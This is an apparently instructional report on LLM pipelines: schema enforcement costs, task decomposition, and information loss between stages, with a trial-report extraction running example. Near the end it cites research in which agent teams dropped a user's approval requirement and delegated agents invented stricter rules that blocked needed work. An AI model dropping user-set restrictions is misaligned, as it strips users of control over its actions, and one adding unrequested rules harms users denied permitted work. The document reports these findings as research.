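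In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found a less favourable trade-off in three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Across five kinds of short reasoning problem, enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100%. The share that contained the right answer fell from 19.7 to 11.0%, and the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9%. However, many of the right answers lost to enforcement had been in JSON that a program could not use, so the share of outputs that were right and usable barely changed, from 12.0 to 11.0%. The larger practical harm is that enforcement turned failures that a parser would have rejected into records that it accepts.

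In a second test by Ray, a model with 1.5 billion parameters filled in the details of a calendar appointment. All the outputs were valid JSON whether the prompt merely requested the format or software enforced it, but accuracy was 91.5% when the format was requested and 48.0% when it was enforced. Almost all the additional errors were in the duration. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid appointment lasting 180 minutes.

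Masking alone should not cause such a loss if every answer already fit the schema, because a mask that blocked only invalid text would have left those answers unchanged. Either the decoder also blocked text that the validator accepts, such as fields in a different order, or the two runs differed in some other way. Ray also found that one model's accuracy depended on which software enforced the schema. A group that turns enforcement on should therefore recheck the values, even if the model's JSON was already valid.

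### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A drop in accuracy after switching to JSON can come from the prompt's request for JSON or from the token mask that enforces the format. Verma separated the two effects by running three models on 200 school arithmetic problems, five times each, with reasoning switched off.

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
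| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Asking for JSON improved accuracy on two models but lowered it by 3.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy on all three, though the figure for gpt-oss-20b is less certain because its results varied more. In an early run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% without any format. Verma traced the low score to reasoning, which was still on and reached the token limit before the model answered. Left uncorrected, this would have made JSON look far better than it was.

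In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the main cause. They tested six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on mathematics, science and logic in four formats. Of 39 combinations with a significant loss or gain, 36 already had it when the prompt requested the format without enforcing it. The request accounted for an average loss of 3.9 points, and enforcement for 1.6. Adding examples or a full description of the schema left most of the loss in place.

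Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, which did better with a JSON request on Verma's school problems but lost 9.1 points on the competition mathematics used by Lee and colleagues. Structured answers were usually shorter than free ones, and the request was most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when it greatly changed the answer's length. Easy problems need less reasoning, so there is less to lose when the format changes. Llama-3.1-8B's 25-point loss still needs another explanation, since its prompt stayed the same.

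The drop in performance seems small for several recent closed models, which are available only through their makers' services. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average with JSON enforced than with no format. GPT-5.4 nano's results with JSON ranged from 2.0 points worse to 4.4 points better. But enforcing XML, another text format, lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 59 points because it wrote placeholders instead of working out answers. Four closed models are too few to support a general rule.

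Even a very large model can lose accuracy when the format is enforced. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that enforcement cut the first-try accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%, but raised another model's from 0% to 75%. For the trial reports, the group should test a sample both ways, with JSON requested and with JSON enforced, and compare the values as well as the share of records that its program can read.

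### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model work out the answer in free text and apply the format only to the result. A reasoning model can do this within one call, because its scratchpad comes before the formatted answer. Lee and colleagues found that turning on reasoning improved accuracy with structured output by 9.2 points on average. It raised accuracy significantly in 43 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles.

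They also tried using two calls, one to answer the question with no mention of a format and another to rewrite that answer to fit the schema. This raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, helping in 42 comparisons and hurting in only two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. It is also already a small prompt chain, so the group would try the single-call options first.

If a model has no separate scratchpad, software can turn on the schema constraint partway through the response. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then mask every token that would break the schema. The token that normally ends the model's answer is a safer trigger than an opening brace, which can also appear in the middle of the reasoning. On school arithmetic, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.9% when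 the schema also covered its reasoning, 74.7% when a second model did the formatting, and 77.9% when the constraint was turned on partway through.

The method preserves whatever conclusion the model has reached. In the paper's worked example, dancers swap partners and the model has to choose who is dancing with Bob at the end. It names the right person and the schema makes it write the matching letter, but it gets several swaps wrong in its reasoning, and checking that the JSON is valid doesn't reveal those errors.

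If developers cannot control the decoder to this extent, they can put a free-text field before the answer in the schema. In a small experiment on four models, Ray found that this raised the share of usable, correct answers from 26.8% to 36.5%. Letting the models reason before any formatting raised it to 40.7%. The free-text field goes first because an explanation written after the answer cannot change it. For the trial records, the model could first copy the sentence that gives the number of participants and then fill in the number.

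### Which failures remain

Suppose the group applies these repairs to its sample of 200 reports, in which 36 records were wrong. It removes the conflict over doses, adds an example of assigned and analysed participants, restates the definitions after the report, raises the reasoning effort and enforces a schema that permits `null`.

| Failure | Wrong records before | Wrong records after |
|---|---|---|
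| Participants analysed instead of assigned | 12 | 2 |
| Value of the wrong type | 6 | 0 |
| Blank field although the report gives the value | 5 | 1 |
| Plausible but wrong value | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 36 | 13 |

Record accuracy rises from 82% to 93.5%. The second figure is probably a little high because the group chose the repairs after studying these same reports, and the group should check it on newly labelled reports. Most of the remaining errors are plausible values that fit the schema, such as the effect on a secondary outcome entered where the effect on the main outcome belongs.

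To decide whether another stage could help, the group asks for each of the 13 wrong fields by itself, five times, with the same definition and report. Suppose the model gets six of them right every time. The rest of the task was interfering with those fields, and a separate call for them could bring record accuracy to 96.5%. The answers for four others change from run to run, so comparing runs or checking the value against the report may catch the error. The last three are wrong every time. Dividing the task would not fix them, and the group would need a stronger model or a person to read the reports.

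## Dividing a task into stages

In the sample of trial reports, six of the 13 remaining errors disappeared when the group asked for the field by itself. Decomposition applies that fix to the whole task. If focused calls raise field accuracy from 98% to 99% and errors are independent, the accuracy of a 12-field record rises from 78% to about 89% (0.99^12). But dividing a task can also cause errors that a single call would not make, and their number depends largely on where the developer divides it.

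### Where to cut

Part of a task suits a separate call if the developer can state it fully without the rest, which often means rewording it. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one half of the list contains 3, 8 and 9 and the other contains 5, 7 and 12. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its half, the merge step receives 8 and 7, and the right answer, 5, is lost. Each call has to return its two smallest numbers instead.

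It also helps to be able to check the result of each part. A program can test whether a sentence copied from a trial report occurs there, but it cannot test a stage whose job is to "understand the trial". Finally, little information should have to pass between parts. Splitting the work by report meets this condition, because no field in one record depends on another report.

Cutting each report into three-page blocks would be a bad choice. Suppose page 3 gives death within two years as the main outcome, and a table on page 9 lists hazard ratios for five outcomes without marking the main one. The call that receives page 9 lacks the information needed to identify the right ratio and might return 0.71, the ratio for hospital admission. A program that searches the report for 0.71 will not catch the error, because that number is in the table.

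Xu and colleagues call this kind of loss the "silo effect". They separate it from other losses by writing a divided system's score, as a share of the ideal score, as a product of three ratios:

```
system score / ideal score  =  task × merge × worker

task    = best possible score from perfect partial results
          / ideal score

merge   = actual merge step's score on perfect partial results
          / best possible score from them

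worker  = actual merge step's score on the calls' own results
          / its score on perfect partial results
```

When the task ratio is low, better models do not help, because dividing the task lost information needed for the answer. A developer can measure part of this loss by giving the merge step partial results that a person has prepared. If the merge step scores 0.95 out of 1 with those results but 0.86 with results from the model calls, better calls could recover up to 0.09. Recovering the remaining 0.05 would require a better merge step or a different division of the task.

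### Fixed sequences

The simplest arrangement is a list of stages that the developer writes in advance:

```
x = input
for each stage in the developer's list:
    x = CALL(instruction for this stage, x)
return x
```

Dividing a task into stages suits work that follows the same steps every time. In *Prompt Chaining in Practice*, Lazarev (2025) used this method to write a digest of education papers published in July 2025. One stage sorted the titles and abstracts into five themes, another wrote a paragraph on each theme, and the last joined the paragraphs and added a conclusion. For comparison, Lazarev also put all these steps into one prompt and refined it over several rounds.

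The chain succeeded in its only run, while the single prompt succeeded in three of six. The chain's output also overlapped slightly more with a digest of the same papers that an expert had written by hand, scoring 0.507 on a scale from 0 to 1, against an average of 0.486 for the successful single-prompt runs. A single success is very weak evidence that the chain is more reliable, because a chain that failed as often as the single prompt did would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in one run.

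The two systems also had different assignments. The single prompt required one integrated analysis and ruled out a breakdown by topic, while the chain's last prompt specified the five theme paragraphs followed by a short conclusion. Two of the single prompt's three failures were sets of five separate theme summaries, close to what the chain was supposed to produce. Lazarev does not name the model, and one digest on one subject cannot show how well either method works elsewhere.

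*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. EffGen is open-source software for running agents on small models. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B completed 62.5% of tasks with single prompts and 86% with chains of three or four steps.

| Type of task | Single prompt | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 67% | 89% |
| Analysis | 71% | 91% |
| Writing code | 58% | 83% |
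| Tasks across three or more fields | 54% | 81% |

The comparison omits the number of tasks and who judged success. The paper's example of a research chain begins with a web search. If the single prompts had no search tool, part of the gain came from the tool.

A better-documented test in the same paper found a smaller effect. When Srivastava and colleagues removed decomposition from the full system, the 7B model's average accuracy on 13 benchmarks fell by 4.7 points. The drop was 3.3 points for a 1.5B model and 5.5 points for a 32B model, so the benefit did not shrink as models grew. These averages include many simple questions that EffGen does not divide. It scores each task from 0 to 10 on features such as length and number of requirements, and by default divides only tasks that score at least 7.

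Fixed sequences can still produce weaker output on hard inputs. *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (Dhingra, Menon and Antony, 2026) describes a six-stage process for turning business requirements into technical documents, with a person checking the output after each stage. Across 15 documents, writing time fell from 793 hours to 300. Reviewers accepted 91% of the content unchanged in the simplest document but an average of 62.5% in the four most complex. The team had earlier tried single prompts, which produced generic text with missing sections, but did not measure those attempts. The results therefore support the process as a whole, including the human checks, but do not show how much dividing the task contributed.

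### Independent calls and a merge

If the parts do not depend on one another, separate calls can handle them at the same time:

```
for each part, in parallel:
    result[part] = CALL(shared rules, question for this part, source)
return MERGE(all results)
```

The parts can be fields, documents or sections of a text. For the trial records, a few lines of code can merge the results by copying each value into its place. Merging results into an essay or a summary usually requires another model call. Yang and colleagues warn that parallel calls can reach conflicting conclusions, which are hard to combine.

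In *RegExtract*, Circi, Lionti and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to divide a task much like the one with the trial reports. They had GPT-4o fill in 14 fields from 20 US state documents on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Six fields describe the document and eight describe each regulation in it. Asking for each of the six document fields in a separate prompt gave no clear overall advantage. It helped with some fields, such as the document's legal status, but the researchers concluded that most fields needed more context.

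They also tried a coarser division, with one prompt for the document fields and another for the regulations. The average score for the regulation values was 0.71, the same as when one prompt asked for everything. That score may overstate how well the divided version did, because the averages exclude documents with unusable output and the regulation prompt gave usable output for only 16 of the 20. With so few documents and one older model, the results are mainly a reason for the group to test its own division before trusting it.

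*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports that a prompt devoted to one field tends to produce a plausible value even when the document does not contain one. The paper's system therefore adds a second call that lists the values it finds in the whole document. If only the field prompt returns a value, the system assigns that value lower confidence.

Another option is to divide the work by decision instead of by field. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that extracting a record in one pass combines several decisions: whether the thing described exists, which fields apply, what their values are and whether those values agree. In the trial job, one call could list which of the twelve fields a report gives, and later calls could extract only those.

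### Questions that build on earlier answers

Some questions are hard to state precisely until another one has an answer. Least-to-most prompting, which solved the word-joining task described earlier, handles them in order:

```
questions = CALL("List the simpler questions, easiest first", task)
answers = empty list
for each question in questions:
    add CALL(task, answers so far, question) to answers
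return the last answer
```

For a trial report, the first question might be what the trial's main outcome was. If the answer is death from any cause, the next question is when that was measured. If the answer is two years, the last question is what the estimated effect on death from any cause was at two years. This is much narrower than asking for "the effect", so the model is less likely to choose the wrong row of a table.

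A wrong first answer can misdirect every later call. If the model wrongly names hospital admission as the main outcome, the later calls will probably return the right time and effect for hospital admission. The record will then be wrong in three or four fields but consistent, so comparing the fields with one another will not detect the error.

### Plans written by a model

When the necessary steps differ from one input to the next, a model can write the plan before any work begins:

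```
plan = CALL("List the steps and what each one depends on", task)
while some steps are unfinished:
    run every step whose inputs are ready
return the combined result
```

A linear plan puts the steps in sequence, while a graph plan records which steps depend on which, so that independent steps can run in parallel. Both approaches need a sound plan. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) examined 120 plans that Qwen2.5-72B had written for questions that combine several facts. Most were usable, but weaker models were less dependable.

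In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of plan with single calls, using GPT-4o-mini. They also built a system in which one call reads the question and chooses among six methods, from a direct answer to a graph plan. The software runs that method, and another call rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system switches to a different method, up to three times.

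The table gives each method's score out of 100, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Task | One call, step by step | Linear plan | Graph plan | Method chosen per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 93.2 (396) | 92.3 (2,443) | 90.7 (1,943) | 93.6 (517) |
| Competition mathematics | 50.7 (890) | 52.1 (10,521) | 48.1 (4,330) | 52.4 (2,560) |
| Writing code | 86.3 (725) | 83.2 (7,887) | 84.0 (3,857) | 88.6 (846) |
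| Story with five trivia answers | 49.8 (591) | 62.8 (8,630) | 64.6 (3,432) | 59.2 (2,903) |
| Story with ten trivia answers | 51.2 (816) | 54.2 (18,784) | 64.1 (6,596) | 55.7 (1,462) |
| Questions across several documents | 63.0 (1,467) | 63.2 (8,255) | 65.5 (6,600) | 65.3 (1,640) |

The paper's plain baseline, which the table leaves out, told the model to output only the final answer. It scored 33% on school arithmetic, so almost any method would have beaten it. Compared with the call that reasons step by step, which is a fairer baseline, planning improved scores on mathematics and code little or not at all and used several times as many tokens. A sixth method, in which the model alternated between thinking and working on a subtask, scored highest on code, at 90.1.

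Plans helped most with the stories, each of which had to include the answers to five or ten trivia questions. This task is easy to divide because a model can answer the questions separately and then write the story. With ten questions, graph plans did better than linear plans, gaining 13 points over the single call rather than 3 and averaging 4.0 calls rather than 8.4.

Choosing a method for each question worked well on documents, where it nearly matched the graph plan's score with a quarter of the tokens. It did worse on the stories, where division helped most. The confidence check seems to matter more than the choice of method. On code, removing the check lowered the score to 86.0, slightly below the score of the ordinary step-by-step call.

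The system probably uses more compute than the paper reports. It makes at least three calls per question, to choose a method, run it and rate the answer, but the reported averages range from 1.1 to 2.3 calls. These averages apparently omit the calls for choosing and rating, and the token figures may too.

Liu and colleagues also tested different sizes of model for planning and for carrying out the steps on competition mathematics problems. Using a larger model to carry out the steps raised accuracy more than using a larger planner. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to spend more on the model that carries out the steps, provided the planner can write a valid plan.

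### Recursive division of long inputs

If an input is too long for one reliable call, software can keep splitting it until the parts are short enough:

```
SOLVE(question, text):
    if the text is short enough:
        return CALL(question, text)
    split the text into parts
    results = SOLVE(reworded question, part) for each part
    return CALL("Combine these results", question, results)
```

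Splitting a long input into chunks suits searching, counting and summarising, where a short result can replace a long passage. Xu and colleagues found that weaker models working on separate chunks could beat GPT-4o reading a large input in one call. The models they tested had context windows of at most 128,000 tokens, so the input length at which splitting starts to help is probably greater for current models.

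A *recursive language model* decides how to divide a text. The text stays outside the prompt, and the model writes code to inspect it and calls itself on the parts it selects. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (Mitra and Ulukus, 2026) links several such runs in a chain. Each run starts with a fresh context and has the original question and text, plus short notes and files from earlier runs. In a counting task, one run might list possible events in a file, the next might correct the list, and a third might count the entries.

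They compared the chain with a single attempt by the same model, GPT-5-mini, on four tests of long inputs:

| Test | Accuracy, single attempt | Accuracy, chain | Cost per task, single attempt | Cost per task, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 87% | 92% | $0.11 | $0.21 |
| BABILong | 44% | 59% | $0.13 | $0.32 |
| LongBench v2 | 41% | 52% | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| OOLONG-real | 14% | 38% | $0.14 | $0.44 |

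The average gain was 13.75 points, and the average cost rose from $0.125 to $0.315. The chain cost an extra $2.00 for each additional correct answer on RULER, where many tasks only require finding a passage, and $1.25 on OOLONG-real, where the model must combine many small observations.

Mitra and Ulukus do not report results for a single attempt with the same budget, or for one recursive run without the chain, so the gain could come from extra computation, recursion or the fresh starts. They also do not say how many questions they used, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown. They acknowledge that if the first run defines an event wrongly, later runs may keep that definition and build on it.

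### How fine to cut

Dividing a task into smaller parts makes each call easier but creates more places for errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a task as far as possible, into one step per call, which requires error correction because any call can fail. Dividing a task can also lose information. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), pipelines did worse than a single call even when every stage received the original problem again.

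Dividing a task into a few stages can work better than dividing it into many. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a single call gets 98% of fields right, three calls get 99% and twelve calls get 99.2%, but each additional call has a 1% chance of returning values that do not fit the rest of the record.

| Calls per report | All twelve fields right | No mismatch between calls | Record accuracy |
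|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 100% | 78% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 12 | 91% | 90% | 81% |

Going from three calls to twelve makes individual fields slightly more accurate but whole records less accurate. If the mismatches were ten times rarer, twelve calls would produce the more accurate records, at about 90%. Choosing the number of calls therefore requires measuring both kinds of error.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) calls the best size for a subtask an open question and suggests that it may depend on the size of the model. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) tries to replace judgement with measurement. It translates a task into formal constraints, estimates its complexity and divides it accordingly. On database queries, this scored 3 to 8 points higher than Tree-of-Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning. However, many tasks,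 including reading a trial report, are hard to express as constraints.

Xu and colleagues offer a simpler way to choose a chunk size for long texts. They run the whole system on a few random documents at each candidate size, then use the size with the best average score for the remaining documents. This works best when input length is the main source of error, because accuracy then tends to peak clearly at one size. A developer can use the same approach to choose the number of fields per call.

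### Two divisions of the trial reports

The group considers two ways to divide its repaired prompt. One makes twelve calls, each with the full report and the definition of a single field, and a program assembles the record. The other makes three calls, each for a set of related fields:

```
                            +--> PARTICIPANTS --+
                            |                   |
trial report --> TREATMENT -+                   +--> record
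                            |                   |
                            +--> RESULT --------+
```

The treatment call extracts the registration number, condition, drug, daily dose and comparison. The other two calls receive its answers along with the full report. The participants call extracts the two group sizes and the number of serious adverse events. The result call extracts the main outcome, the time of measurement, the estimated effect and its interval.

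The difference matters when a trial has several treatment groups, such as one that compares 20 mg and 40 mg of a drug with a placebo. If the rule is to record the higher dose, then with twelve calls, the prompts for the dose, the group size, the effect, its interval and the adverse events must all repeat this rule, and every call must apply it correctly. If one call fails, the record may combine the 40 mg dose with the number of people who took 20 mg. Both values appear in the report, but they belong to different groups. With three calls, the treatment call chooses the dose once and the others use its choice.

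The group runs both versions on its 200 labelled reports, with these invented results:

| | Single call | Twelve calls | Three calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records left from the single call | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| New wrong records | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Total wrong records | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Record accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The twelve calls correct all six errors caused by interference between fields but introduce six mismatches. The three calls correct five of the errors and introduce one. Checking only the fields that used to fail would have made the twelve-call version seem the best of the three.

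Even this improvement could be due to chance. The three-call version changed the outcome of only six records, correcting five and breaking one. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 22% of the time. If a new sample of 400 reports gave the same proportions, with ten records corrected and two broken, that probability would fall to about 4%.

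## Passing information from one stage to the next

In the group's three-call pipeline, the participants and result calls receive both the full trial report and the treatment call's answers. Many pipelines pass on only the previous stage's output, because the source is too long to send again or because each stage has a separate role. A later stage then has only the information that an earlier one included in its output, so the chain can fail even if every stage follows its instructions.

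Suppose a first stage is told to list the numbers and the question in this problem: "Ana has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben. How many does Ben have?" It might write "12 apples; 3 times; how many does Ben have?" The list is accurate but leaves out whose apples the 12 are. A second stage that sees only the list could multiply and answer 36 instead of 4.

### The decomposition tax

*The Decomposition Tax*, from September 2026, measures how much accuracy pipelines lose in this way. Its main pipeline has four stages, each a single call. The first stage reads a mathematics problem and lists the numerical quantities and the question, and the others work from there to an answer. In the strict version, each later stage reads only the output of the stage before it. The full version *re-grounds* every later stage by placing the original problem above the previous stage's output. Both versions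 use the same model, stages, instructions and output limit.

```
decomposition tax  =  accuracy when every stage sees the problem
                      - accuracy when only the first stage sees it
```

The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from each of two sets. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, and GSM-Hard is a harder version of a set of school arithmetic problems.

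In the main pipeline, the full version's advantage over the strict version was largest for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict version and 55.5% in the full version, a difference of 40.5 points. It solved 79.5% in a single call, so re-grounding closed about 63% of the gap between the strict pipeline and a single call. That share is typical of the cases in which a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline.

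Most models lost accuracy. Of 20 models, 17 had a tax on MATH-500 whose 95% interval was entirely above zero, and 16 had one on GSM-Hard. (The 21st model's context window was too short for the standard output limit.) Newer models lost accuracy too. Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in one call but only 45.0% in the strict pipeline, and its tax was 37.0 points.

Re-grounding makes the input longer, which might help by itself. To test this, the researchers blanked out all but at most one word of each GSM-Hard problem and kept the layout. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, yet accuracy on three models fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points. The tax on GSM-Hard therefore seems to come from the missing content rather than the shorter input. The researchers did not run a placebo test on MATH-500 or try letting the strict pipeline use the extra tokens for something useful,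 such as a second attempt.

When shown half of a problem's words, each of the three models tested recovered almost none of the loss, although the prediction had been at least 30%. Showing three quarters of the words recovered only 15 to 40%. A mathematics problem with gaps in it is often unsolvable, so these results may be weak evidence about a well-chosen excerpt from a long document.

### What the earlier stage writes

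Changing one instruction can remove most of the loss. An experiment with a three-stage pipeline varied what the first stage had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. The table gives the loss in percentage points for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500.

| What the stage passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

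The two instructions differ only in the words "every relationship stated between them". Adding those words to the list instruction lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

Prose had a less consistent advantage. It lowered the tax for seven of the nine models on MATH-500 but made little difference to most models on GSM-Hard. Prose may help because a relationship such as "Ana has three times as many as Ben" is harder to leave out of a sentence than out of a list of numbers. When a program has to read the message, the designer can get the same benefit by giving each relationship its own field.

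The exact wording matters too. Removing mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage pipeline reduced the penalty for passing a bare list by 11.5 to 35 points on the seven models that had one, perhaps because some models had taken "the numerical quantities" too literally. But the same change to a four-stage pipeline left the penalty in place on four of five models, so plainer wording doesn't reliably fix the problem.

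### Which stage should see the source again

If only one later stage can see the original problem, showing it to the stage that solves the problem can help more than showing it to the earliest, even though all the others depend on the earliest. One experiment used a pipeline in which the first stage restated the problem in full, the second reduced it to a bare list and the third solved it. With Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing the original problem to the third stage recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points of accuracy recovered by showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

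Showing the original problem again to the stage after the information was lost worked better than showing it to the stage before the loss, on all seven models and both problem sets. On MATH-500, showing it to the earlier stage was worse than no repair on all seven models. Showing the problem to the second stage again could not help the third, because the second stage already had a full restatement and its instruction still told it to write a bare list.

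Developers would find this easier to apply if they could tell from the prompts which stage needs the problem. The researchers proposed that, after a lossy message, a stage told to output only an expression would lose accuracy, while a stage free to reason afresh would not. They recorded their predictions before running two new pipelines. Of the four predictions that could settle whether the rule held, three failed and the fourth could not be scored. In one pipeline, the stage that was free to reason lost more accuracy than the restricted one on all four models. Its losses reached 46 points, while the restricted stage lost at most 9. The stage that was free to reason also did most of the solving, which may be why it lost more.

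Other predictions failed too. The researchers had expected almost no tax when a stage passed on the relationships, but Qwen3-4B lost 34 points on MATH-500 in such a pipeline. They had also expected the tax to have the same causes in newer models, but in Gemma 4 12B it depended mainly on whether the receiving stage could reason afresh, and hardly at all on what the sender wrote. Without a reliable rule, a developer has to re-ground one stage at a time and measure the gain from each.

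### Whether the loss carries over to other tasks

The 40.5-point figure comes from an unfavourable case. The researchers wrote the pipelines by hand, and the strict version hides the problem and all earlier outputs except the latest. Many real pipelines pass on more. The researchers also tested six models on a task outside mathematics, but they could compare the results cleanly with MATH-500 for only two of them, using two pipelines each. For those two, the tax was 15.5 to 27.0 points on MATH-500 and −5.0 to 7.5 points on the other task.

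*The Decomposition Tax* also cites a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which a Claude model answered questions by first dividing them into smaller ones. Accuracy was 85.6% when the model answered the smaller questions in one context and 81.8% when it answered each in a separate context. Using separate contexts also took more calls, so the 3.8-point difference is not due only to hiding information.

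A stronger model sometimes writes more complete messages. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave models simulated bank customers to vet. In a three-stage pipeline, each later stage saw only the previous stage's summary. Of the facts that had to pass through two summaries, Qwen2.5-32B dropped 9 of the 16 it had discovered, and GPT-4.1 mini dropped 1 of 30. The last stage failed to refer a risky customer for review when a warning sign was lost, and it referred a harmless one when the evidence that cleared the customer was lost. These counts are small, and only 8 of 596 runs handled the whole case correctly.

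But a more capable model does not always pass on a complete message. Xu, Zhang and colleagues built 600 office tasks for *MasDrift* (2026) in which the user required later approval for certain actions. Teams using only GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped that restriction in 44.7% of runs, compared with 1.2% for teams using only the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. In supervised teams, more than 70% of the losses occurred at the first handoff, when the lead model restated the task.

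The researchers compared two fixes. Checking every action against rules taken from the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. Passing the rules from agent to agent blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, because the agents made the rules stricter as they delegated. These results concern permissions, but they agree with the mathematics results that going back to the original is safer than relying on a relayed version.

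The best evidence on current large models comes from *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026). Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules and tested six models on them, including GPT-6 Astra. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less as a chain of agents than as a single agent. After eight rounds, most chains had reached the level that a single agent reached after about four.

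Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier rounds, but kept the note's 300-character limit. This recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra on the ten games with the largest losses for each model. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note, or to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

Asking for "every relationship" produced a large gain in the mathematics pipelines because the relationships were in the problem the model was given, so an instruction could make the model copy them. In the games, the model had often not yet worked out the rule, so no instruction could make it write the rule down. A stage that reads a whole trial report is like the mathematics pipelines, because the details it needs are in its input. A stage that summarises page 3 before page 9 has been read is like the games, because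 it lacks the information needed to pick out the details that will matter. Each summary should therefore be written from the source. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the same advice and warn that source links, qualifiers and open questions are the first things to disappear from a summary of a summary.

### Sources attached to each value

The test closest to the trial-report job comes from materials science. In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025) used o3-mini to extract 47 fields for each of 396 materials in 100 articles. They compared a single call against two pipelines that extracted composition and processing first, then microstructure, then properties, and finally checked the result. In one pipeline, every value also carried its supporting passage or reasoning.

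| Method | Extracted values that were right | Reported values that it found | Materials missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 91.4% | 82.8% | 37 |
| Stages | 97.2% | 81.4% | 43 |
| Stages with sources | 97.8% | 94.0% | 13 |

The single call also invented 12 materials, some from descriptions of other people's work. Dividing the task made the values more accurate but did not help the model find more of them, whereas attaching sources did. Without sources, a phrase such as "the FSA specimen" no longer identified a particular material by the final check, and the model merged or deleted entries.

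The later stages in both pipelines could read the original article, so access to the source did not make up for ambiguous messages. The evidence comes from one model and one specialised subject. The experts also saw model output while deciding the correct answers, which could have favoured the pipeline that produced it.

### Designing the message

A short message is enough for some subtasks. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends a separate context when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant material and it is clear what to extract. In its example, one agent reads a customer's order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. A trial's registration number can be passed on this way, but the estimated effect is less suitable because the right number depends on the dose, the outcome and the time of measurement. In the simplified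 mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a handoff is worthwhile if a fresh context avoids more errors over the following steps than the handoff causes.

The group can design each message by listing the decisions the receiving stage must make and giving every fact needed for them a **named field**, so that a program can detect when one is missing. Omissions are easy to overlook in free text. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent briefed its sub-agents in free text while building software. In 29 of 292 builds, it had the name of a required field but left it out of every brief. Among builds for compliance review, those with such an omission scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest.

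Each number needs its unit and a statement of what it measures. Without them, "40" in a trial report could be a daily dose, a single dose or a number of patients. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a database of material properties in which an early audit found that two of seven records the pipeline had marked as reliable were defective. In one of them, the software had misread a unit of electric field as a temperature.

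Each value also needs a quotation from the source and a page number. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model had to pass on every user requirement as an exact quotation, together with a condition that code could test. A program discarded any item whose quotation did not appear in the original request. Some final decisions by Qwen3-8B still broke a requirement, but none did when the researchers replaced the model's list with a correct one, so the remaining errors came from extraction. A model can quote the source exactly and still misread the value, so quotations make errors easier to find but do not prevent them.

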